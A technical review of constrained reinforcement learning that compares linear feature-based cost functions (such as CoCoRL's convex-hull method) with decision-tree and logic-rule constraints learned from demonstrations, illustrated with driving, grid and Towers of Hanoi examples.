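# Linear cost functions and richer learned constraints in safe reinforcement learning

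## Constrained reinforcement learning, features and learned constraints

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions one after another, to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints on how the agent may collect that reward. Engineers usually write these constraints by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how, so researchers have turned to learning them from examples, mostly recordings of people or programs behaving safely. A learning method must assume a form for the constraints, such as a weighted sum of measured quantities or a set of logical rules, and that form limits which safety requirements the method can learn.

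A Markov decision process describes a decision problem, such as driving a car on a motorway, with a set of states (the car's speed and lane, the positions of the vehicles around it), a set of actions (accelerate, brake, steer), and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A reward function $r(s,a)$ gives a number for taking action $a$ in state $s$, in this example the distance covered in that step. A discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward.

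If distance is all that counts, the best policy may well tailgate. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) therefore adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which measures how far a step counts against safety, and a budget $B$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le B$$

Suppose the cost is 1 on every step when the gap to the car ahead is under 20 metres, and 0 otherwise. The constraint then limits the expected (discounted) number of such steps. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget.

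A common way to solve the problem is to train the agent on $r - \lambda c$ and raise the multiplier $\lambda$ for as long as the estimated cost exceeds the budget. With neural networks, this procedure does not guarantee that the final policy meets the budget, as *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out. The procedure resembles subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward, but a fixed penalty can stop preventing violations when the reward changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two routes. The shorter one earns 10 and passes through a forbidden spot, while the longer one earns 9 and avoids it. A penalty of, say, 1.5 on the spot keeps the agent on the longer route, because the shorter one then earns only 8.5. If the longer route later earns only 8, the agent switches to the shorter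 one despite the penalty, whereas a constraint that rules out the spot still keeps the agent away from it.

### Features and two meanings of "linear"

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\, a_t=a\}\Big]$$

Expected cost follows from it in two lines, by sorting the steps of an episode according to the pair visited:

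$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \mathbb{1}\{s_t=s,\, a_t=a\}\, c(s,a)\Big]$$

$$\phantom{J_c(\pi)} = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

The expected total cost is linear in the occupancy measure whatever the shape of $c$, even if $c$ has jumps, curves or depends on many measurements at once. (With continuous states, the sum becomes an integral.) In this undisputed sense, every cost defined on single steps is linear.

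The dispute concerns something narrower. A feature is a measured quantity of a state and action, such as speed or the distance to the car ahead. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used motorway driving as their example and listed what a driver trades off: following distance, distance from the kerb, a reasonable speed, not too many lane changes. They assumed that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of such features. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, make the same assumption about costs. With $d$ features collected in a vector $\mathbf{f}(s,a)$ and weights $w$,

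$$c(s,a) = w^\top \mathbf{f}(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi) = w^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi), \qquad \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The vector $\mathbf{f}(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature. Under a linear cost, these $d$ numbers are all the information about a policy needed to judge its safety. The safe policies are those whose feature expectations lie in a half-space defined by the budget constraint.

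A linear cost whose only feature is speed can fail to distinguish safe driving from unsafe driving. Suppose a car should drive neither too slowly nor too fast. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, extracted limits of this kind from recorded traffic on German motorways, with a lower limit of 20.67 on forward speed and an upper limit of 47.47. A cost of the form $w \times \text{speed}$ only rises or only falls as speed increases, so it cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. Consider one policy that always drives at 34 and another that tosses a coin at the start of each trip, then drives at either 10 or 58 throughout. Abbeel and Ng observed that mixing policies by a coin toss averages their feature expectations, so the two policies have the same expected total of speed. Every linear cost in speed is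 therefore equal for the two policies, although the second always drives outside the limits. If we add a feature equal to 1 whenever the speed is outside the limits, a linear cost can be higher for the second policy, so what a linear cost can express depends on the features chosen.

### A budget for the episode and a condition on every step

In this literature, "constraint", and at times "CMDP", can refer to either of two requirements. One is a budget like the one above, which limits an expected total. The other is that no single step may ever exceed a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common formulations, which divide mainly into those that hold on average and those that must hold with probability 1.

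A policy can keep its average cost within budget and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives an example with a budget of 25. A policy has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within the budget, although one episode in ten costs four times the budget. For some harms, the average is the wrong test. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mentions a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass is on a stable surface. One bad release breaks the glass, whatever the robot did on its other runs.

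A limit on the cost of each step implies a budget for the episode. If the expected cost of each step is at most $b$, then over steps $0$ to $H$ the expected discounted total is at most $b\,(1-\gamma^{H+1})/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of a geometric series. The converse is false, because a policy can incur the whole budgeted cost in one step. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee covers only the expected cost at each step, so it still allows a rare disaster.

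The two demands coincide when the budget is zero. If costs are never negative and their expected total is zero, then with probability 1 no step incurs any cost. Liu and colleagues call this a hard constraint and anything looser a soft one. A small budget also limits the probability of an unsafe step. When an unsafe step costs 1 and a safe one costs 0, without discounting, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of them, so with a budget of 0.01, at most 1% of episodes contain one. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on a version of this bound for humanoid and flying robots, and shows that discounting weakens it by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But a low probability of any unsafe step does not guarantee a low expected number of them. A policy that is unsafe for 50 steps in one episode out of 200 has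 an expected count of 0.25, which exceeds the budget of 0.01 even though 99.5% of its episodes have no unsafe steps.

Wachi and colleagues show that requiring the total cost to stay within a budget on every run, not just on average, is equivalent to requiring each step to cost no more than the remaining budget. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea while the agent is running, with a threshold for each action that depends on the remaining budget and time.

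Papers on learning constraints differ, not always explicitly, in whether a constraint must hold at every step or only on average. Lindner and colleagues use budgets, which constrain the average. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) also uses a CMDP, but requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le 0$ at every step with probability 1. Baert and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their learned formula labels single steps as violations, but they give each violation a cost of 1 and train the agent against a budget, so the rule is enforced only on average.

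### Why learn a constraint, and from what

Abbeel and Ng could both drive but did not believe they could write down a reward function for driving well. Constraints are hardly easier to write down. In Liu and colleagues' example, the safe gap when merging onto a motorway shrinks in slow, dense traffic and grows at high speed in bad weather. People also forget to state constraints that seem too obvious to mention to a human helper. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that should not break plates, whether its task is to make toast or to clean the dishes.

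Constraints are most often learned from demonstrations, an approach called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). ICRL usually assumes that the learner knows the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. It also requires a demonstrator, and Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) note in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* that a person cannot easily demonstrate a task for a robot with a differently built body.

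Chirra and colleagues learn from labels instead. A human or automatic evaluator reviews the agent's run in segments and marks a segment as unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. Every step inherits its segment's label, and a classifier is trained on these labels. Unsafe steps are always labelled correctly, but a safe step can be mislabelled, and if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, the classifier should mark it as unsafe. In theory, then, if the labels cover every state-action pair, the classifier's only errors are safe steps marked as unsafe, and a policy that is safe under the learned cost is also safe under the true one. Only one-step segments are guaranteed to remove these errors, and they require the most human effort.

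Constraints can also be learned from comparisons. In Safe RLHF, people give separate preference labels for the task and for safety, and the learner fits a reward and a cost together. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) objects that real preferences mix several aims without separating them this way.

### What safe behaviour leaves open

Demonstrations of safe behaviour contain no violations, so the inference is ill-posed because many different constraints fit the same data. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, an expert takes a detour across a grid, and three different forbidden regions all account for the path. A barrier across the central row explains the detour. Forbidden cells in the top and bottom rows have little influence on the behaviour, so the path is no evidence for or against them. Kim and colleagues note that it is unclear how to choose between two constraints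 that differ only in states the expert never visits.

To infer more about the constraints, researchers assume that the expert was pursuing a known reward and doing it well. Each higher-reward alternative that the expert passed up is then evidence of a prohibition. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this precise by defining the feasible cost set, the set of all cost functions that explain the expert's behaviour. By one of its lemmas, if some action would have brought more reward than the expert's, the expert must already have been at the limit of the cost budget. Otherwise the expert could have taken the better action some of the time and stayed within the budget.

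Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to robot control. They learn a model of the robot's motion from safe demonstrations, simulate small departures from those demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treat the departures as likely constraint violations. They therefore don't need to collect unsafe data. But the method depends heavily on the demonstrator's skill, because if the demonstrator simply missed a better route, the method would infer a constraint that doesn't exist.

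Even then, a whole set of constraints remains to choose from. Forbidding everything the expert did not do always fits the demonstrations, and Kim and colleagues report that earlier methods often produce something close to this. A popular correction is to prefer the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour. Kim and colleagues pool demonstrations of several tasks that share one constraint. Their condition for identifying a constraint exactly is demanding, since it requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, all of them restricted by the constraint. A grid of 100 cells with four moves per cell would need 400 policies. They consider exact recovery a distraction in realistic problems, and aim for a policy that is about as safe as the expert's and earns at least as much reward.

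Lindner and colleagues drop the assumption of a known reward and accept as safe only what mixtures of the demonstrated policies could produce. This convex-hull method is deliberately cautious. In all of these methods, the designer's choices determine what the demonstrations leave open, and the form of the constraint is a major one of those choices.

### The objection to a linear cost

In December 2023 Baert and colleagues proposed learning constraints with a one-class decision tree, which encloses examples of safe behaviour in boxes, and extracting logical rules from the tree. They described the method of Lindner and colleagues as especially close to theirs, but objected that it learns only a cost that is linear in the features. They wrote that it can handle non-linear constraints by using one-hot features, one for each state-action pair, but only if the pairs are finite and few. They concluded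 that it was unsuitable for their own test problems, which included simulated robots with 20 continuous features and motorway driving with ten.

The objection is correct that the cost is linear in the features, but this is less restrictive than it may seem because the features can be non-linear. Lindner and colleagues also ran a driving simulation with continuous states, where the features included indicators for crashing and for leaving the street. These indicators are sharply non-linear in the car's position, and a weighted sum of them is a usable cost. However, somebody had to supply them, and Lindner and colleagues name access to suitable features as a main limitation. The two methods also constrain slightly different things, since one bounds expected totals and the other classifies single steps.

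There are four forms of constraint to compare. A weighted sum of features describes the motorway car's safety with a short list of weights and a budget. A decision tree, or the rules extracted from it, can express "too fast, or too close to the car in front". Both assign a cost to one step at a time. A formula in temporal logic, a formal language for order and time, can express a requirement such as "stay behind the lorry until the left lane is clear". *ILCL* (2025) describes a search for such formulas that starts from demonstrations. The fourth form is a function, usually a neural network, that computes its own features from raw measurements, so nobody has to choose them beforehand.

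## The case for a linear cost over features

The argument for a linear cost is mostly geometric. When every cost is a weighted sum of features, the safe policies form a convex region, one without dents or holes, so a few safe demonstrations are enough to identify a set of policies that are all safe. Lindner and colleagues used this fact to develop Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). The method works even when the demonstrators' goals are unknown, and it produces an ordinary CMDP that existing algorithms can solve.

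CoCoRL starts from $k$ policies that all respect the same unknown constraints, although their aims may differ. In the driving example, drivers want to turn in different directions and some like speed more than others, but all keep an appropriate distance from other cars. The method assumes $n$ linear costs over the same $d$ features, each with its own weights $w_j$ and budget $B_j$, so a policy is safe if $w_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi) \le B_j$ for every $j$. The designer supplies the features, but the weights, the budgets and the number of costs stay unknown. In a finite problem, the linear assumption excludes no costs, because one-hot features can represent any cost. With continuous states, it does restrict which costs are possible, and the method can only be as good as the features.

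### From demonstrations to budgets

The first step represents each demonstrator as a point in $d$-dimensional space, given by its estimated feature expectations $\mathbf{f}(\pi_i)$. The learner computes this estimate by adding up the discounted features over each recorded episode and averaging the totals.

The next step relies on a short lemma. Take two policies that meet every budget, and a third whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, with weight $\alpha$ on the first. For every cost $j$,

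$$w_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \alpha\, w_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\alpha)\, w_j^\top \mathbf{f}(\pi_2) \le \alpha B_j + (1-\alpha) B_j = B_j$$

so the third policy meets every budget too. A weighted coin toss between the two gives one such policy. But the lemma also covers policies that resemble neither demonstrator, provided their feature expectations fall in the right place, and for these the linear cost is essential. If speed is the only feature and the true cost is high at both ends, matching the feature expectations of a safe driver proves nothing, as with the car that drives at either 10 or 58.

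By repeating the argument, the learner can treat as safe any policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrators' points, the smallest convex region that contains them all:

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{ \pi \;:\; \mathbf{f}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_i), \quad \alpha_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i = 1 \Big\}$$

The convex hull of finitely many points is a polytope, so linear inequalities describe it, one for each flat face. Each inequality is a linear cost with a budget, where the coefficients are the cost's weights and the right-hand side is the budget. The standard Quickhull algorithm finds the faces in negligible time compared with training a policy. A constrained reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises the reward of a new task while keeping each cost within its learned budget. The new reward does not have to be linear in the features.

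The learned costs need not match the true ones in number or meaning. For example, two true constraints may produce a hull with dozens of faces, none of which corresponds to a rule anyone intended.

### Three drivers and two features

Suppose two features of motorway driving, equal to 1 on steps when the car is too close to the one in front and on steps when it is too fast, and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.9, neither total can exceed 10. Write $x_1$ for a policy's expected discounted total of "too close" and $x_2$ for its total of "too fast", and suppose that three safe drivers have these values:

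| Driver | Too close ($x_1$) | Too fast ($x_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 4 |

The hull is a triangle. The side from A to C lies on $x_1 = 1$ and the side from A to B on $x_2 = 1$. Along the side from B to C, $x_1$ falls by 4 while $x_2$ rises by 3, so $3x_1 + 4x_2$ keeps the same value, which is 19 at both ends. Driver A scores 7 on that sum, so the triangle lies on the side below 19. The learned constraints are therefore

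$$-x_1 \le -1, \qquad -x_2 \le -1, \qquad 3x_1 + 4x_2 \le 19$$

or, read as costs, $-f_1$ with budget $-1$, $-f_2$ with budget $-1$, and $3f_1 + 4f_2$ with budget 19.

A new policy at $(2, 3)$, which nobody demonstrated, also satisfies all three inequalities, since $3 \times 2 + 4 \times 3 = 18$. It is a weighted average of the drivers, with weights of 1/12 on A, 1/4 on B and 2/3 on C. It therefore meets the true linear constraints, whatever they are, if all three drivers met them.

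The hull also leaves out many safe policies. Suppose the true limits are $x_1 \le 6$ and $x_2 \le 5$. A policy at $(4, 4)$ is safe, but it scores 28 on the third inequality, so the learner rejects it. The learner even rejects a policy at $(0, 0)$, which is never too close and never too fast, because the first two inequalities require at least as much bad driving as the best demonstrator showed. People know that less tailgating is better, but the data do not rule out a negative weight. A designer sure that no weight is negative can replace the two lower limits with $x_1 \le 5$ and $x_2 \le 4$. Every policy that satisfies the new inequalities has totals no higher than those of some point in the triangle, so its cost is no higher either.

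Lindner and colleagues prove that without extra knowledge of this kind, nobody can safely enlarge the hull, because the true constraints might be exactly the learned ones. In that case, all three drivers were safe and everything outside the triangle is unsafe.

The points can cause numerical trouble. With only drivers B and C, the triangle collapses to a line segment, and a new policy would have to satisfy $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 19$ exactly. This kind of collapse happens routinely when there are more features than demonstrations. The software then builds the hull within the lower-dimensional space that the points span and allows a small tolerance in the other directions. When many demonstrations lie close together, it repeatedly adds the point furthest outside the hull and stops when all the remaining points are close enough. Leaving points out does not reduce safety because it can only shrink the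 hull.

### Unknown rewards, and why a penalty will not do

This construction doesn't use a reward. The learner has to know that each demonstrator was safe, but not what they wanted or how skilfully they pursued it. Methods that treat a passed-up reward as evidence of a prohibition can wrongly infer one when a clumsy driver misses a good route. In CoCoRL, the same driver just adds another safe point. The demonstrators' aims and skill do still affect how much of the true safe set the hull eventually covers.

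Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal, can fail to capture safe behaviour. Lindner and colleagues prove this using a problem with one state and two actions. The problem is like that of a delivery robot that makes a single trip by one of two streets and must not use either street with a probability above 1/2. One cost counts the use of the first street, another counts the use of the second, and each has a budget of 1/2. The only safe policy is to choose each street with probability 1/2.

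The coin toss is optimal under an inferred reward only if both streets give the same reward, since otherwise the robot would do better by always taking the better one. But then always taking the first street is also optimal, even though it breaks that street's limit. More generally, an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas in a CMDP sometimes only random policies are safe.

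A second proof covers a learner that knows the rewards and infers only a penalty shared by several tasks. In the first task, the reward is 1 for either street, so the coin toss is optimal only if the penalty is the same on both. In the second task, the reward is 0 for the first street and 1 for the second, so the penalty must be higher by 1 on the second street. No single penalty satisfies both conditions, but the same two budgets of 1/2 make the coin toss optimal in both tasks.

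*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an everyday task with the same difficulty as these examples. A robot moves between a base and two regions it must monitor. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal odds, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is the best possible.

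The two requirements could instead be replaced with rewards for time spent in the regions, with a reward of 1 for the base. If one region has a higher reward than the other, the best policies neglect the region with the lower reward. If both regions have the same reward and it is above 1, the best policy stays in one of them permanently. If it is below 1, the best policy returns to the base every second step, which leaves only half the time for two regions that together need two thirds. If every reward is 1, all policies earn the same, so the reward does not favour the required behaviour. No fixed set of weights therefore reliably produces that behaviour.

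This also matters for the last step of CoCoRL, because many constrained algorithms train on a weighted sum and adjust the weights during training. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that such an algorithm may not converge to an optimal policy, even though the sequence of policies it produces can meet the requirements over time. They solve this by including the current weights in the state given to the policy and continuing to update them while the robot operates. Lindner and colleagues avoided the problem in their grid experiments by using linear programming, which can return a stochastic policy directly.

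Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the constraint is often an unnecessary complication when the learner knows the reward. Multiplying a linear cost by $\lambda$ gives another linear cost, so the learner can absorb the multiplier into the cost it is learning. Inferring a constraint then becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, with one fewer layer of optimisation. Their simplified method matched or outperformed earlier methods on a set of continuous-control benchmarks.

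Their result is compatible with the proofs about the delivery robot. Each of the robot's tasks has a suitable penalty, zero for the first task and 1 on the second street for the second task. But no single penalty suits both, and CoCoRL is meant to learn a constraint shared across tasks. Even a suitable penalty only makes the two streets equally good, so the unsafe policies are optimal along with the coin toss.

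*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares learning a cost with learning a correction to the reward, when the reward is known. In its upper bounds, learning the correction takes fewer samples by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. However, the correction provides weaker safety in new environments.

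### Grids and an intersection

Lindner and colleagues compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The first infers a reward for every demonstrator and adds the average to the reward of the new task. The second splits each inferred reward into a personal part and a shared penalty. The third is given the demonstrators' true rewards and infers only the shared penalty. They also tested a simple copying method that stores the demonstrators' policies and picks whichever earns the most reward on the new task.

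The first experiments used grids of 10 by 10 cells, with 20 goal cells that gave a reward of about 1 each and 10 cells with limits on how often the agent could visit them. Each grid had four constraints with randomly drawn budgets, which the researchers redrew when no policy could meet them. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and their reward approached the best safe value as the number of demonstrations grew. The inverse reinforcement learning methods, even the one given the true rewards, caused many violations. In a supplementary plot, however, the other two became safe with enough demonstrations, though they got less reward than they could have.

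Copying did exactly as well as CoCoRL as long as the agent's moves had the same effects as in the demonstrations. This is because a reward that is linear in the features reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner, and every corner is a policy that somebody has already demonstrated. In the example with three drivers, a reward of $x_1 + 2x_2$ gives 3 to A, 7 to B and 9 to C, and no mixture beats C. A learned constraint becomes useful when the task or the surroundings change and the old policies no longer fit.

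The second set of experiments used a simulated four-way intersection, where a car could speed up, slow down and choose to turn left, turn right or go straight. Nine features described its driving. Three recorded which exit it had reached, two gave its speed and heading angle, and the last four indicated undesirable events. The true constraints limited those four events:

| Event | Most steps on which it may occur |
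|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 20% |
| Being too close to another car | 20% |
| Colliding | 5% |
| Leaving the road | 10% |

"Safe" in these results means within those budgets, so a policy that spends 4% of its steps in collision would qualify. The researchers generated synthetic demonstrations by optimising a driving controller for drivers with randomly drawn destinations and preferences for speed and heading, all under the same four limits.

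Over five random seeds, CoCoRL consistently returned safe policies, and they earned high rewards once it had about 200 demonstrations. With fewer demonstrations, the hull was sometimes so small that the search algorithm found no policy inside it. The program then fell back on a policy that keeps the car still before the intersection and earns no reward, which accounts for some of the safe results at low numbers of demonstrations. Whenever the search did find a policy inside the hull, that policy met the true constraints.

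Inverse reinforcement learning produced cars that usually avoided crashes, because a crash also lowers the reward, but broke the speed and distance limits that conflicted with their goals. Copying the demonstrators got a higher reward than CoCoRL when the tasks and traffic were similar to those in the demonstrations, because the researchers supplied the demonstrators' exact policies and no search was needed.

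A third test had no dynamics, only a single state and random linear constraints on a vector of actions. CoCoRL never returned an unsafe solution in this test. It needed more demonstrations as the number of features rose, but the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

All of these experiments had linear true costs by construction. The grids had a separate feature for each state-action pair, so any cost would be linear in those features. At the intersection, each true cost was one of the four event indicators with a weight of 1, and the learner received those four features when it inferred the constraints. The experiments are good evidence that the method works when its assumption holds, but they do not test constraints that depend on a feature the learner was not given. Linear true costs are common in the field. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement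 Learning* (2022), which presents a set of standard test problems, lists as a limitation that their true constraints are mainly linear, although the learner is not given this information.

### Learning a linear limit while acting

CoCoRL learns from finished demonstrations and limits the expected total cost. An agent can also learn a linear cost without demonstrations, even when it must stay within a limit on every step while it learns. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh et al., 2025) studies an agent that acts for $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. After every action, the agent observes a noisy reward and a noisy cost, and the true cost may never exceed a limit $\tau$.

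This takes much stronger assumptions than CoCoRL. The rewards and the transition probabilities must be linear in the features as well as the costs, an arrangement known as a linear MDP. In every state the agent must also know one action $a_0$ that is safe, with a cost of zero. From the costs it has seen, the agent estimates the weights by least squares, and it permits an action $a$ only if

$$\hat{w}^\top \Delta + \beta\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_{\Lambda^{-1}} \le \tau, \qquad \Delta = \mathbf{f}(s,a) - \mathbf{f}(s,a_0)$$

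The first term is the estimated cost of moving from the safe action to $a$. The second is a safety margin, which is large in directions the agent has rarely tried and shrinks as it gathers data (the matrix $\Lambda$ records what it has tried). Among the permitted actions, the agent takes the one with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward.

The difficulty comes from gaps in the set of available actions. Suppose an action is a number, larger is better, and only numbers from 0 to 1/3 and from 2/3 to 1 are available. If the estimated limit is 0.66, the best permitted action is 1/3. If the estimate rises to 0.67, the best action jumps to 0.67. A merging car faces a similar gap, because it can creep forward and let the other car pass or accelerate and go first, but the speeds in between lead to a collision. The usual proofs fail when such jumps occur, because they require small changes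 in the estimates to have small effects on the value of a state.

Roknilamouki and colleagues avoid this problem with an opening phase in which the agent tries random actions at a small distance $\epsilon$ from the safe one, measured in feature space. These actions are safe from the start. The weight vector has length at most $\sqrt{d}$, so a move of length $\epsilon$ adds at most $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$ to the cost, which is less than $\tau$ because $\epsilon < \tau/\sqrt{d}$. After this phase, the estimates are accurate enough to keep the permitted set stable under the paper's Local Point Assumption. The assumption requires that actions close to the safe one are available in all directions, and that an action whose cost is within $\iota$ of the limit has available neighbours in the direction of the safe action.

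The paper measures performance by regret, the total reward that the agent loses over all $K$ episodes compared with the best safe policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors in the number of episodes and similar quantities, the bound is

$$\text{Regret}(K) = \tilde{O}\left( \Big(1 + \frac{1}{\tau}\Big) \sqrt{\log\Big(\frac{1}{\tau}\Big)\, d^3 H^4 K} \;+\; \frac{1}{\epsilon^2 \iota^2} \right)$$

The first term grows with the square root of the number of episodes, $K$, so running four times as many episodes doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per episode. Doubling the number of features multiplies this term by about 2.8, and a stricter limit also increases it. The last term bounds the regret from the opening phase. With high probability, the agent never breaks the limit, even during learning.

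A simulation of the merging car supported this. With an opening exploration phase of 2,000 episodes, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes. The car stayed in its lane throughout, whatever the length of the opening phase. Lane keeping suits a linear cost because sideways position was one of the six features and the constraint set lower and upper limits on it. A separate module, trained beforehand, blocked speeds that would have led to a collision, so the agent did not have to learn to avoid the other car.

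## The case for decision trees and logical rules

In CoCoRL's intersection tests, the learner received a feature equal to 1 whenever the car was too close to another, so someone had already chosen the distance threshold. Rule-learning methods try to learn such thresholds from the demonstrations. Their rules compare measured quantities with numbers and join the comparisons with "and" and "or", as in "speed above 47, or speed above 30 and gap below 20".

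Many hazards are defined by bounded regions. A pillar occupies a patch of floor, and a robot carrying a full cup must keep the cup's tilt between two limits. A weighted sum of the raw measurements cannot isolate such a region, for the same reason that a cost linear in speed cannot penalise both slow and fast driving. Rules are also easier to check. A driver can judge whether a speed limit is sensible, but would struggle to judge the cost $3f_1 + 4f_2$ with a budget of 19.

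A CMDP can still represent a learned rule as a cost of 1 on every step that breaks the rule and 0 on every other step. The rule then serves the same purpose as the indicator features that a designer supplies for CoCoRL.

### Forbidding one thing at a time

The simplest rule forbids a single state or action. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a general model of cars, with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². The law on a particular road may forbid every state above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may rule out every acceleration above 4 m/s². Their learner starts with the general model, a known reward and some demonstrations, and infers the missing constraints. It can forbid a state, an action or a feature. Forbidding a feature means forbidding every state-action pair for which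 that feature is positive.

To choose among these candidates, the method assumes that a demonstrator follows a trajectory with a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Better trajectories are then more likely, but worse ones remain possible. A constraint removes some trajectories, and the others become more likely in proportion. If the trajectories that constraint $C$ removes had a total probability of $p_C$, the probability of $N$ independent demonstrations $D$ becomes

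$$P_C(D) = \frac{P(D)}{(1-p_C)^N}$$

as long as $C$ forbids none of them. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without contradicting any demonstration.

Suppose ten people walk from a door to a desk. The model gives a probability of 0.6 to paths that cross a certain floor tile and 0.05 to paths that pass through a far corner, but nobody enters either place. Forbidding the tile makes each demonstration 2.5 times as likely, and all ten together about 9,500 times as likely. Forbidding the corner makes all ten together only 1.7 times as likely. So the tile is probably blocked, while the corner may just be out of the way.

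Without further limits, the best constraint would forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do, since this removes the most probability. Scobee and Sastry avoid that result by adding one candidate constraint at a time and recalculating the probabilities after each addition. They stop when the next candidate would bring the model's predictions only slightly closer to the demonstrations. This greedy procedure may miss the best combination, but its first two constraints remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and for longer lists the figure never falls below about 63%.

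Tests of the method used a 9 by 9 grid, where simulated agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified forbidden features, actions and states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for that goal would almost never make that move anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the learned constraints matched the data closely, but many of them were false.

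In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had first learned a reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle but marked only some of the cells it covered, because ruling those out was enough to make paths through the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells outside the obstacle.

The method's formula is exact only when each action's outcome is certain, and the algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstrator obeys it. If one person stepped on the tile, the algorithm would stop considering it as a possible constraint, however many others had walked around it.

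### From forbidden cells to general rules

A list of forbidden cells does not show what they have in common. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Logic Constraint Inference*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023) added a step that looks for a general rule using inductive logic programming, which searches for a set of logical rules that fits given examples. Baert's doctoral thesis, *Learning Symbolic Representations from Demonstration for Interpretable Agent Behavior* (2025), reprints the paper and illustrates the method with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

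The learner first finds the best way to move three disks when no rule applies. It puts the smallest disk on the middle peg, the medium disk on top of it, and the largest disk on the right-hand peg. The resulting position is likely for a player who ignores the rules, but it never occurs in the demonstrations, so the learner marks it as forbidden, following the same reasoning as Scobee and Sastry.

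A program called ILASP then searches for rules that permit everything in the demonstrations and exclude everything marked as forbidden. The learner works out which other states and actions the rules exclude, removes those too, and starts the next round. For the puzzle, ILASP found a single rule, which forbids disk $V_1$ from lying on disk $V_2$ if $V_1$ is larger. The rule covers every illegal position, including those the learner had not marked.

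People helped the search considerably by supplying concepts. For the disks, they defined when one is "on" another, and ILASP could combine this concept only with comparisons of two disks' numbers, which followed the order of size. For traffic, they supplied concepts such as being on a road, being in front of a junction and having a car on the right. *ILCL* relies less on fixed templates because its genetic algorithm exchanges parts of candidate formulas, but it searches for constraints in temporal logic.

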